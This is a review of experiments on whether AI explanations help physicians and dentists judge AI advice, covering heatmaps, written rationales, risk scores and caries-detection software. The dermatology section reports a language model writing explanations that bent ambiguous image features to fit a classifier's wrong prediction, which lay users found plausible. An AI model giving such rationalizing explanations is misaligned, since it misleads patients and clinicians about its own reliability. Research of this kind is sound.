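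When the AI's advice was right, most explanations helped a little, and those that pointed to the finding on the image tended to help most. There is much less evidence that explanations help physicians reject wrong advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps recovered at most a modest share of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians who saw wrong advice with a highlighted area were correct less than a quarter of the time. The main exception is that Kayser and colleagues found that a visibly bad explanation can reveal a mistake.

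Less experienced physicians often, but not always, gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, as they did in the aneurysm experiment. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, lists 17 studies that compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts. Nine found a similar improvement, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts did. Seven of 11 other comparisons found no clear relationship between expertise and whether clinicians followed the AI. Most of this evidence concerns AI advice in general, so it can't show who benefits from explanations.

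If non-experts do follow marks more readily, a display that suits a radiologist could mislead an emergency physician. The emergency physician may also benefit more from the software, such as at night when no radiologist is available. A hospital would need separate results for the staff who will use the software, including how well they perform when it is wrong.

### Simulated AI and frequent errors

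Researchers often simulate the AI so that they can control when it is wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues, and Gaube and colleagues in 2021 did. The errors they choose may differ from those of a real model. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, whereas a real model may fail most often on blurred or unusual images, where physicians also struggle. Simulated explanations may also be tidier than real ones. A neat box around a lesion doesn't have the coarse grid of Grad-CAM or the instability that laboratory tests found in heatmaps.

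Other experiments used working models but arranged the cases. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately made their biased models extreme, and a hospital would be unlikely to encounter such a simple fault in an approved product. Kayser and colleagues selected 80 of 160 cases for a balanced spread of good and bad explanations. Their results show what can happen with each combination, but not how often it would occur with a given product.

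The AI also makes errors much more often in these experiments than a hospital would usually accept. It was wrong in 20% of cases in the head CT trial, 30% in the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues, and 50% in the survey by Wagner and Schlippe. Researchers need many errors to measure how errors affect physicians with few participants, but the average accuracy depends on the share of wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would have an overall accuracy of about 62% if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if 5% were, assuming that they behaved the same way in both cases.

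Physicians might respond differently to frequent errors than to rare ones. Someone who has just noticed several mistakes is likely to check the next suggestion carefully, while someone who has seen hundreds of correct ones may stop checking. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore underestimate how readily physicians accept a rare error. They could also overestimate it, because some researchers encouraged trust at the start. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five verified aneurysms that the software had found and told them to look at its marks before reading the original images.

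Roughly 2% of people have an aneurysm, but more than half of the 20 scans in the study by Kim and colleagues had one. If only 2% of scans had one, most of the software's marks would probably be false, so radiologists may learn to dismiss them, including some correct ones.

The participants' decisions also had no consequences for patients, and most could not order another test or ask a colleague. Many used the AI for only a session or two. A radiologist who uses the same software every day might learn that it often mistakes vessel loops for aneurysms, and could then discount those false alarms without an explanation from the software.

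## Experiments with risk scores, treatment advice and written explanations

Physicians have no image to check when an AI gives a risk score or treatment advice. The few experiments on lists of factors for such output were mostly small, and their results conflict on whether a list makes clinicians follow the advice more closely. Written explanations had clearer effects. In two experiments, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a third, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasons, although part of this advantage probably came from a more accurate model.

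### Lists of factors

For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs in 16 patient cases each, shown on a computer. In some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a simple display of how much each item of patient data had contributed to it. The AI's suggestions significantly changed what the doctors prescribed, but the display had no additional effect.

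Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to change their prescriptions because of them. The experiment measured how much doctors changed the doses, so it can't show whether the new doses were better for the patient.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, did find that an explanation increased the AI's influence. Their 28 participants were healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's medical history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the AI's prediction and then estimated again. The researchers calculated how far the participant had moved:

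weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

The AI always predicted a heart attack, which counted as an estimate of 100%. A participant who raised their estimate from 40% to 70% moved half of the way to the AI's, giving a weight of advice of 0.5. The median weight was 0 when the AI gave only its prediction, so at least half of the participants ignored it. The median rose to 0.31 when the AI also highlighted the past diagnoses that had most influenced its prediction, named missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing.

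The two experiments may disagree because the intensive care doctors already followed the suggestion to a considerable extent without an explanation, so adding one could change less. The participants in the heart attack experiment mostly ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation.

Each of those participants judged only two patients, one with an explanation and one without. The AI was right about both, so moving towards its prediction was always an improvement. Panigutti and colleagues leave the study of wrong suggestions to future work, but they cite a 2021 experiment on choosing antidepressants as a sign that explanations may not stop clinicians from relying on a flawed algorithm.

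The explanation influenced participants even though most were dissatisfied with it. After seeing only the prediction, 54% had asked for an explanation. When they got one, a doctor complained that deciding had become "a lengthy and arduous process", and others asked for a version in ordinary language or a number for the risk.

### Adding more detail

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether more information is better. They asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI and then ten at each of four levels of detail:

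1. The AI's classification.
2. The classification with a probability for each of the three categories.
3. The same, with the estimated location of the tumour.
4. The same, with separate areas for high and low confidence in the location.

At every level, clinicians were more accurate with AI than without it. They classified about 74% of images correctly at the first two levels. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower at the third and fourth levels, and both drops were statistically significant. Clinicians also took longer at the fourth level than at the first, agreed with the AI less often and found its suggestions harder to understand.

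These levels add only probabilities and detection marks, so none of them explains the model. The result is surprising, since marks on the scan helped readers in the head CT trial described earlier. Fatigue may be one reason, because all the clinicians saw the levels in the same order, with the most detailed displays last. The 7-point drop is also less than one extra mistake in ten images, and a slightly harder set of images could have caused it. The experiment is a reason to test a detailed display before adopting it, but it doesn't show that detail itself does harm.

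In a study of sleep recordings, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from a more transparent display. The participants were eight professionals who look for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that are important in diagnosing sleep apnoea. They marked arousals by hand, with an opaque AI, and with a transparent version, using the AI either from the start or to check marks they had already made.

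Transparent assistance worked best as a check, raising the median score for identifying individual arousals by about 30% compared with opaque assistance. But most participants preferred to have the AI from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with little or no change.

The transparent version showed which signals, such as particular channels of the brain recording, contributed to each detected arousal. It also showed the model's confidence and the threshold at which it reported an event. Participants could have used the confidence alone to decide which detections to doubt, so the experiment doesn't establish that explaining the signals caused the improvement. The researchers also scored participants against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so participants who deferred to the AI would tend to score higher. Professionals in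 sleep medicine often disagree about which events count as arousals.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A language model can give its reasons in prose, which is closer to the way a colleague would explain a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, consisting of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, which gave 2,020 assessments in total. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

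- A single diagnosis, with at most a brief reason that mostly repeated the case description.
- Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- One diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

According to the results section, the step-by-step rationale improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with radiologists who had no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The abstract gives this gain as "12.2%". Comparison with the single diagnosis is the fairer test of the explanation, and there the gain was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

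The table shows how each group performed and how often its members gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues reported results for correct and incorrect explanations separately.

| | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
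| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The first column shows that the two formats also differed in accuracy, which complicates the comparison. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses, so the radiologists who saw a rationale got the right advice on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. If the two formats otherwise succeeded on the same cases, the extra right answer could raise the group's average by at most 5 points, because one case in 20 is 5%. A realistic figure would be lower: if radiologists solved that case 90% of the time with right advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice, the gain would be 2.5 points. The model's higher accuracy could therefore account for a good part of the 7.2 points, but probably not all of them.

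Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with different results. They first adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with a rationale as with the single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). If radiologists got 70% of cases right with the single diagnosis, they would get about 79% right with the rationale.

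Second, they looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were correct in 94.0% of these cases with the rationale, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list of five. The difference between the rationale and the single diagnosis was not significant. Judging by the percentages and group sizes, this comparison used only eight of the 20 cases, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The high accuracy in all three groups also suggests that the AI was right in these cases, so they are of little use for testing whether a rationale helps radiologists notice an error.

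Other adjustments weakened the result too. After accounting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the single diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer significant. After accounting for the time they took and the length of the texts, it shrank to 2.5 points. The second adjustment may overcorrect, because a rationale is necessarily longer than a diagnosis and may help because radiologists take the time to read it carefully.

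According to Spitzer and colleagues, a step-by-step rationale helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with a rationale as with a single diagnosis. They did better with the rationale than with the single diagnosis because they did better on cases where GPT-4 was right, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it gave a rationale. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often, for any reason, would generally have improved their results.

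The list of five possible diagnoses did worst, although physicians routinely consider several. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of conditions that are not on it. They also note that the format could suit a more accurate model. GPT-4 was already old when they ran the experiment in late 2025, and a newer model would make different mistakes.

Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so one group may have been more skilled by chance. The experiment also did not test whether the written reasons were faithful.

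### Wrong advice with reasons

*AI Transparency Paradox* has the clearest experimental figures on wrong advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more money for giving more points to the right diagnosis. ChatGPT-4o was correct about 73% of the time.

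The researchers independently varied whether the advice included clinical reasons and whether it gave one diagnosis or a probability for each of several. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the right diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, no reasons | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One diagnosis with reasons | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities, no reasons | 85.7% | 18.2% |
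| Probabilities with reasons | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Probabilities gave students some protection from wrong advice, perhaps because "60% appendicitis" leaves more room for doubt than "appendicitis". Adding reasons removed most of that protection. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes a prediction seem more certain than it is. Students who saw probabilities with reasons still did slightly better when the advice was wrong than those who saw one diagnosis without reasons.

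With both formats combined, reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, according to the paper's main table. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, and the text gives 6.0 and 4.4, so the exact sizes are uncertain, although the directions agree. At this AI's accuracy, the net-effect formula given earlier produces an average gain of about 3.3 points from the table's figures and about 1.9 from the abstract's. The reasons would lower average accuracy if the AI were right less than 44% of the time by the table's figures, or less than 52% by the abstract's.

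Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had the right diagnosis in mind before the AI contradicted them. They had given that diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%, which fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one. Most of the drop therefore came from the advice itself, but the explanation added 14.4 points. When students started with the wrong diagnosis and the AI was right, explanations helped by about as much, raising the average probability they gave the right diagnosis from 74.6% to 88.4%.

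Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the weight students gave its advice. Even without explanations, this figure was higher than the AI's actual accuracy of 73%, and explanations raised it further, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. That would help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which a hospital would have to check for each product.

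The participants were medical students, and they answered written questions from a test bank instead of examining patients. Their answers may be a reasonable guide to how junior doctors would respond, but they can't show whether a more experienced specialist would give up a correct diagnosis as easily.

### Lay users and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of the study by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia described earlier from a news report. It compares people with different amounts of training and gives the results for each type of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how their accuracy changed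 with the AI, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised lay users' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so lay users' accuracy rose by about 3 points overall.

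AI could still do more harm than good despite an average gain of this size. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. A person wrongly persuaded that a melanoma is harmless may delay treatment, while one who is wrongly alarmed will usually just see a doctor.

A language model wrote the explanations after a separate image classifier had made its prediction, so they described the photograph and not the classifier's reasons. The language model rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it interpreted an ambiguous feature to fit the prediction. In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation wrongly matched the mole's features to the warning signs of melanoma, such as two halves that differ in shape. Xu and colleagues point out that such an explanation is misleading but seems plausible to someone without medical training.

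Lay users also accepted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. When the prediction was right, they were more accurate with a poor written explanation than with a poor heatmap or a poor set of similar images. This suggests that they responded more to the text's fluency than to its quality.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points on its own and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. News reports nevertheless concluded that physicians did best without an explanation.

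Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to medical expertise. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the physicians got only about one case in nine right on their own, so they had little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, the score would not change. The radiologists in the mammography and aneurysm experiments had more accuracy to lose, and the less experienced ones either lost accuracy or became less confident in correct readings.

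To address the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied more on the AI. The researchers classified participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. On such a hard task, this measure partly reflects skill. Someone with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would miss both of two cases 78% of the time, and would then look deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate before they saw the AI. The comparison with students therefore only weakly supports the idea that expertise protects physicians.

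When physicians saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first, but the order did not affect final accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if physicians saw them before forming a view. Both could be right, since early advice is easier to adopt whether it is good or bad.

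In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT News on another idea from the dermatology researchers. The user would give a diagnosis first, and the AI would then suggest other conditions to consider. These suggestions would resemble the list of five diagnoses that worked poorly for radiologists, but users would see them only after giving their own answer. Neither experiment tested showing such a list after the user's diagnosis.

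### Trust and accuracy

Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust, although developers often justify them by saying that they do. In their 2024 systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care*, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five, made no significant difference in three, and could raise or lower it in two. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary of the findings, clear explanations that matched medical intuition tended to raise trust, while ambiguous or very technical ones could lower it.

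The review is about trust, so it can't show whether the clinicians who trusted the AI more also made better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone from the same year, covered performance in 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its output. Most of the experiments were not medical, and explanations could still work well in a particular task even if they made no difference on average.

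Some individual experiments with clinicians measured both opinions and decisions, which allows a more direct comparison. The table shows what changed when clinicians saw explanations, or extra detail that the researchers called explanations, compared with AI output alone.

| Experiment | Clinicians' opinions | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | No significant change in trust | Followed the AI more (all advice was right) |
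| Rezaeian and colleagues | No significant change in trust | About 7 points less accurate at the two most detailed levels |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step rationale | Similar ratings of helpfulness | 7.2 points more accurate before adjustment |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* | Higher trust and confidence | No significant change in accuracy |

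Trust and accuracy did not rise together in any of these experiments. Accuracy rose or fell without a change in opinions, and trust rose without a gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later eye-tracking study by the melanoma group, did report that explanations made dermatologists more accurate. The benefit may be small enough that the group's earlier experiment did not detect it.

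The breast imaging experiment suggests why trust is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Clinicians' trust in a suggestion correlated strongly with their agreement with it (0.85). If clinicians trust the AI mainly when it shares their opinion, a high trust rating is weak evidence that the AI is right. Their trust was also substantially higher after using the AI than before the experiment, even when it gave only a classification. Using the system seems to have raised trust more than any of the added detail did.

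Written explanations may have helped physicians in the dermatology study recognize which of their diagnoses were likely to be right. Without AI, the physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.08. With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist. Physicians in the experiment didn't have these options, so it couldn't show whether confidence that better matched accuracy would have led to better care.

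## Studies with dentists

Most experiments with dentists test whether AI helps them find caries on radiographs. In some, dentists found more lesions with the software, and in others they mainly made fewer errors of one kind but more of another. In all these experiments, the software marked where it detected a lesion without showing why. The experiments therefore measured the effect of AI assistance, and there is almost no evidence on what an explanation would add for dentists.

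### Two reviews of explainable dental AI

Al-Hammad and colleagues found Grad-CAM in 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method across 61 studies. They also recorded how researchers had evaluated the explanations. None of the studies tested faithfulness, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels and running the model again. In 56 studies, researchers checked whether the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy, usually just by looking at it. One study measured clinicians' trust in the explanations, and three measured usability.

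Few of these studies examined a case like the disputed bitewing. Only three dealt with caries on bitewings or similar close-up radiographs, while 15 dealt with forensic questions, such as a person's age or sex. Two studies, one on orofacial pain and one on orthodontics, tested their model on images from another institution. None of the 13 caries studies therefore showed that its model, let alone its heatmaps, would work elsewhere.

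Researchers sometimes treat a plausible heatmap as evidence of benefit. *An Explainable Two Stage Deep Learning Framework for Pericoronitis Assessment* (2026) used Grad-CAM heatmaps to explain a model that detects signs of inflamed gum around a partly erupted tooth. The paper reports feedback that the highlighted regions corresponded well with clinically relevant findings in over 84% of cases, and cites this as support for the usefulness of explainable AI. But this figure measures how plausible the heatmaps are, not how faithfully they show what the model relied on.

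Al-Hammad and colleagues counted 16 studies in which people assessed cases or model outputs, but such studies don't necessarily test the explanations. *Insights into Predicting Tooth Extraction from Panoramic Dental Images* (Motmaen, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which is in both reviews, compared a model with five dentists and specialists, all of them co-authors. The model was better at predicting from a cropped X-ray whether a surgeon had removed the tooth, with an area under the curve of 0.901, compared with 0.797 for the dentists. Motmaen and colleagues also produced heatmaps and found them comprehensible, but the dentists rated the teeth without them, so the experiment didn't test whether heatmaps would improve dentists' decisions.

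The second review, by Thaweesapphithak and colleagues, rated 14 of its 19 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small retrospective datasets, weak reference standards and a lack of testing on outside data. Only one study, by Dangsungnoen and colleagues, examined how explanations affected people's understanding. It tested a system that predicts a person's sex from a panoramic radiograph, which shows all the teeth and both jaws. The system combined SHAP values for the radiograph with written explanations from the language model Gemini. The participants were 24 dental and data science students.

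The review by Thaweesapphithak and colleagues reports that the explanations improved the students' understanding and trust, with scores of 7.29 for understanding and 3.85 for trust. It does not give the scales or the scores without explanations, so the size of the improvement is unclear, and it rates the study at high risk of bias. Even a large improvement would be weak evidence about dental care, because some of the participants were not training to be dentists and the task involved no diagnosis or treatment.

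### The ADEPT trial in numbers of teeth

The ADEPT trial of AssistDent was the only study that Thaweesapphithak and colleagues rated at low risk of bias in every domain. The software's arrows raised sensitivity from 44.3% to 75.8% and lowered specificity from 96.3% to 85.4%. To illustrate these percentages, suppose that dentists read 1,000 tooth surfaces, 200 of which have an enamel lesion.

| | Without the software | With the software |
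|---|---|---|
| Lesions found | 89 | 152 |
| Lesions missed | 111 | 48 |
| False alarms | 30 | 117 |

With the software, the dentists find 63 more lesions and raise 87 more false alarms, or about 1.4 additional false alarms for each additional lesion. This ratio is higher in patients with less caries. If only 50 of the 1,000 surfaces had a lesion, the dentists would find about 16 more lesions and raise about 104 more false alarms, or between six and seven for each additional lesion.

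The harm from a false alarm depends on what the dentist does about it. A dentist who follows guidelines manages an enamel lesion without drilling. The dentist advises the patient on diet and cleaning between the teeth, perhaps gives a fluoride treatment, and checks the surface again on the next radiograph. If the surface was sound, the patient has lost some time and money.

Drilling does permanent damage because enamel does not grow back. To reach the surface where two teeth touch, the dentist usually has to cut through sound enamel and dentine from above, and the drill can also damage the neighbouring tooth. The filling will eventually need replacing, and Devlin and colleagues describe a cycle of increasingly large restorations that can end in extraction. They therefore want dentists to find lesions early enough to avoid the first filling. If dentists drilled 5% of the 87 additional false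 alarms, about four sound surfaces would enter this cycle for every 1,000 they read.

The benefit of detecting the 63 additional lesions is also uncertain. Some would have stayed small without treatment, and others would have grown until they needed a filling. The trial measured detection on 24 radiographs and did not follow any patients, so it can't show how many fillings the arrows would prevent or cause.

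The size of the gain may also depend on how the trial defined a lesion. At least three members of an expert panel read each radiograph, and a surface counted as having a lesion if any one of them marked it. The same panel labeled the data used to train the software. The arrows may therefore have helped dentists read radiographs the way this panel did, as well as see caries. The gain might have been smaller with a different panel, or if a majority had been required to mark a lesion.

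Reviewers disagree about the quality of the trial. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* (Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues, 2026) included it among 28 studies and rated all of them at high risk of bias, most often because researchers had treated teeth or surfaces from the same patient as independent. This usually makes results look more precise than they are, but it would be unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in ADEPT.

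### More lesions found and more invasive treatment

Mertens and colleagues (2021) had 22 dentists each read some radiographs with dentalXrai Pro, another program that marks caries on bitewings, and some without it. Chaple Gil and colleagues report that average sensitivity was 72% without the software and 81% with it, and that specificity did not differ significantly. But dentists chose invasive treatment more often when they used the software.

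According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, sensitivity clearly improved only for enamel caries, not for lesions that had reached the dentine. Enamel lesions rarely need a filling, so finding more of them should mostly lead to more preventive care, and some of the additional invasive treatment may have been unnecessary. Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries* quotes the researchers' warning about overtreatment. They suggest giving dentists evidence-based treatment recommendations for lesions of different depths, which would not require explaining the model.

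*Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* (Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) examined whether better detection was worth its cost. Chaple Gil and colleagues report that costs and tooth retention were similar with and without AI, with substantial uncertainty. The trial did not follow patients, so both outcomes came from a model of what would happen to the teeth over time.

The trial also recorded where the dentists looked. *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023) compared 170 usable eye-movement recordings made without AI with 179 made with it. According to Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues' summary of the results, dentists using AI looked at teeth with caries or fillings sooner and more often, and spent less time on healthy teeth.

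The software's marks make reading more efficient when they are right. When the software misses a lesion, dentists may pay less attention to the unmarked tooth than they would have without the software. One of the German dentists whom Müller and colleagues interviewed had feared this effect.

Two of the researchers, Falk Schwendicke and Joachim Krois, had co-founded dentalXr.ai, the company behind dentalXrai Pro. Arsiwala-Scheppach (2022) disclosed this in slides about the eye-tracking work, *Impact of AI on gaze patterns of dentists*. Schwendicke and Krois also co-authored the trial by Mertens and colleagues.

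### Students, dentists and radiologists in Amsterdam

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues, who reported no conflicts of interest, tested a later version of dentalXrai Pro and found nearly the opposite. Six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists judged 369 tooth surfaces on 25 bitewings, first without the software and then, at least four weeks later, with it. They recorded whether each surface had a lesion, how deep the lesion was and how sure they were.

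With the software, only the students became significantly more accurate at finding lesions and judging their depth. They found hardly any more lesions and improved mostly by making fewer false marks. General dentists and radiologists found fewer lesions with the software than without it. On 1,000 surfaces with 200 lesions, the general dentists' figures would mean 16 fewer lesions found and 40 fewer false alarms, whereas ADEPT's figures would mean more lesions found and more false alarms.

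The software's own performance probably explains this pattern. On its own, it found 55% of the lesions, fewer than any of the three groups found without it, but it almost never marked a sound surface. Dentists who moved towards its answers therefore missed more lesions and made fewer false marks. AssistDent seems to have had the opposite effect on dentists. The effect of marks depends on how readily the software places them, which a manufacturer can change by adjusting a threshold.

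The rise in confidence occurred in all three groups. Without the software, every group was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. With it, this difference shrank among the students and general dentists, so their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The difference remained clear among the radiologists.

Everyone read without the software first, so practice could account for some of the change in accuracy, confidence or speed. The groups were also small. The researchers calculated that the study had adequate power for the students but only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect among the general dentists. The lack of a significant change in the dentists' overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the software made no difference.

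### Early-career dentists and panoramic radiographs

In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), twelve dentists with up to three years of experience read 402 panoramic radiographs with and without AI. The researchers randomised which came first, avoiding the problem of a fixed order. The dentists' sensitivity for teeth with caries was 67.4% without AI and 82.4% with it, while specificity hardly changed. With AI, they also read each radiograph about 15 seconds faster.

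Dentists who missed the most lesions on their own improved the most with AI. Four dentists found less than 62% of the carious teeth without AI, and their sensitivity rose by 14.5 to 37.4 percentage points with it. The other eight gained 5.1 to 12.3 points. An average gain of 15 points would therefore overstate the benefit to a dentist who already reads these images well.

The AI's marks neither reduced false alarms nor made them more common. With or without AI, the dentists marked at least one tooth on about 40% of the radiographs that had no caries. Wu and colleagues recommend that dentists confirm suspected caries by examining the patient and, where needed, taking bitewings. They counted only lesions that had spread beyond the enamel, so their results don't apply to the early enamel lesion on the disputed bitewing. The paper lists the company DeepCare among its authors' affiliations but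 declares no conflicts of interest.

The table compares the caries trials. They used different images and definitions of caries, so changes within each row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Trial | Readers | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | 23 dentists in two groups | 44.3%, 75.8% | 96.3%, 85.4% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 22 dentists | 72%, 81% | No significant difference |
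| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues | 6 students | 59%, 60% | 95%, 97% |
| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues | 6 general dentists | 72%, 64% | 92%, 97% |
| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues | 6 dental radiologists | 78%, 70% | 91%, 94% |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 early-career dentists | 67.4%, 82.4% | 97.2%, 97.4% |

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Most of these trials report dentists' average performance and don't separate cases where the AI's marks were right from cases where they were wrong. Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022) made this distinction on a very small scale in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*. They asked 41 dental students whether each of five molars had lost bone between its roots. Twenty of the students also saw a version of each radiograph on which an AI had coloured the supposed bone loss yellow.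 The AI was right about four of the five teeth.

On the fifth tooth, the AI marked bone loss that the specialists had not found, and students who saw the colouring were significantly more likely to report it. On the other four teeth, the two groups did not differ significantly. The students followed the wrong mark even though the researchers had told them the AI was about 80% accurate. But a result from one tooth is weak evidence, and the three specialists who set the correct answers agreed only moderately with each other.

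Other results suggest that dental readers can also rely too little on AI. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* describes an earlier experiment in which participants predicted whether removing deep caries would expose the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth. The researchers scored them with the macro F1, an average that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. Participants scored 0.59 on their own and 0.61 with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 0.71.

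Neither experiment compared the AI's output with and without an explanation, so they can't show whether an explanation would have led the students to doubt the wrong mark, or the participants in the pulp experiment to accept more of the correct predictions.

### What the software displays

Dentists in the caries trials saw where the software had found something, but little else. The descriptions below apply to the versions tested, and manufacturers may have added features since.

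AssistDent puts an orange arrow at each suspected enamel lesion and a purple circle on each tooth it has analysed. The circle lets dentists distinguish a tooth the software has checked from one it has failed to recognise. Dentists can add, move and delete the arrows. DentalXrai Pro highlights the region of each suspected lesion, but in the Amsterdam study it did not indicate the lesion's depth. A member of the expert panel therefore had to assign a depth to each region before the researchers could compare the software with the readers.

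Wu and colleagues built a system that draws coloured outlines around suspected caries. Dentists could switch the outlines on and off but not edit them. The system showed no probability or confidence score, so they could not distinguish a mark that the model had scored as almost certain from one that had barely passed its threshold. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend that future software show its level of certainty across the image, along with the stage of each lesion.

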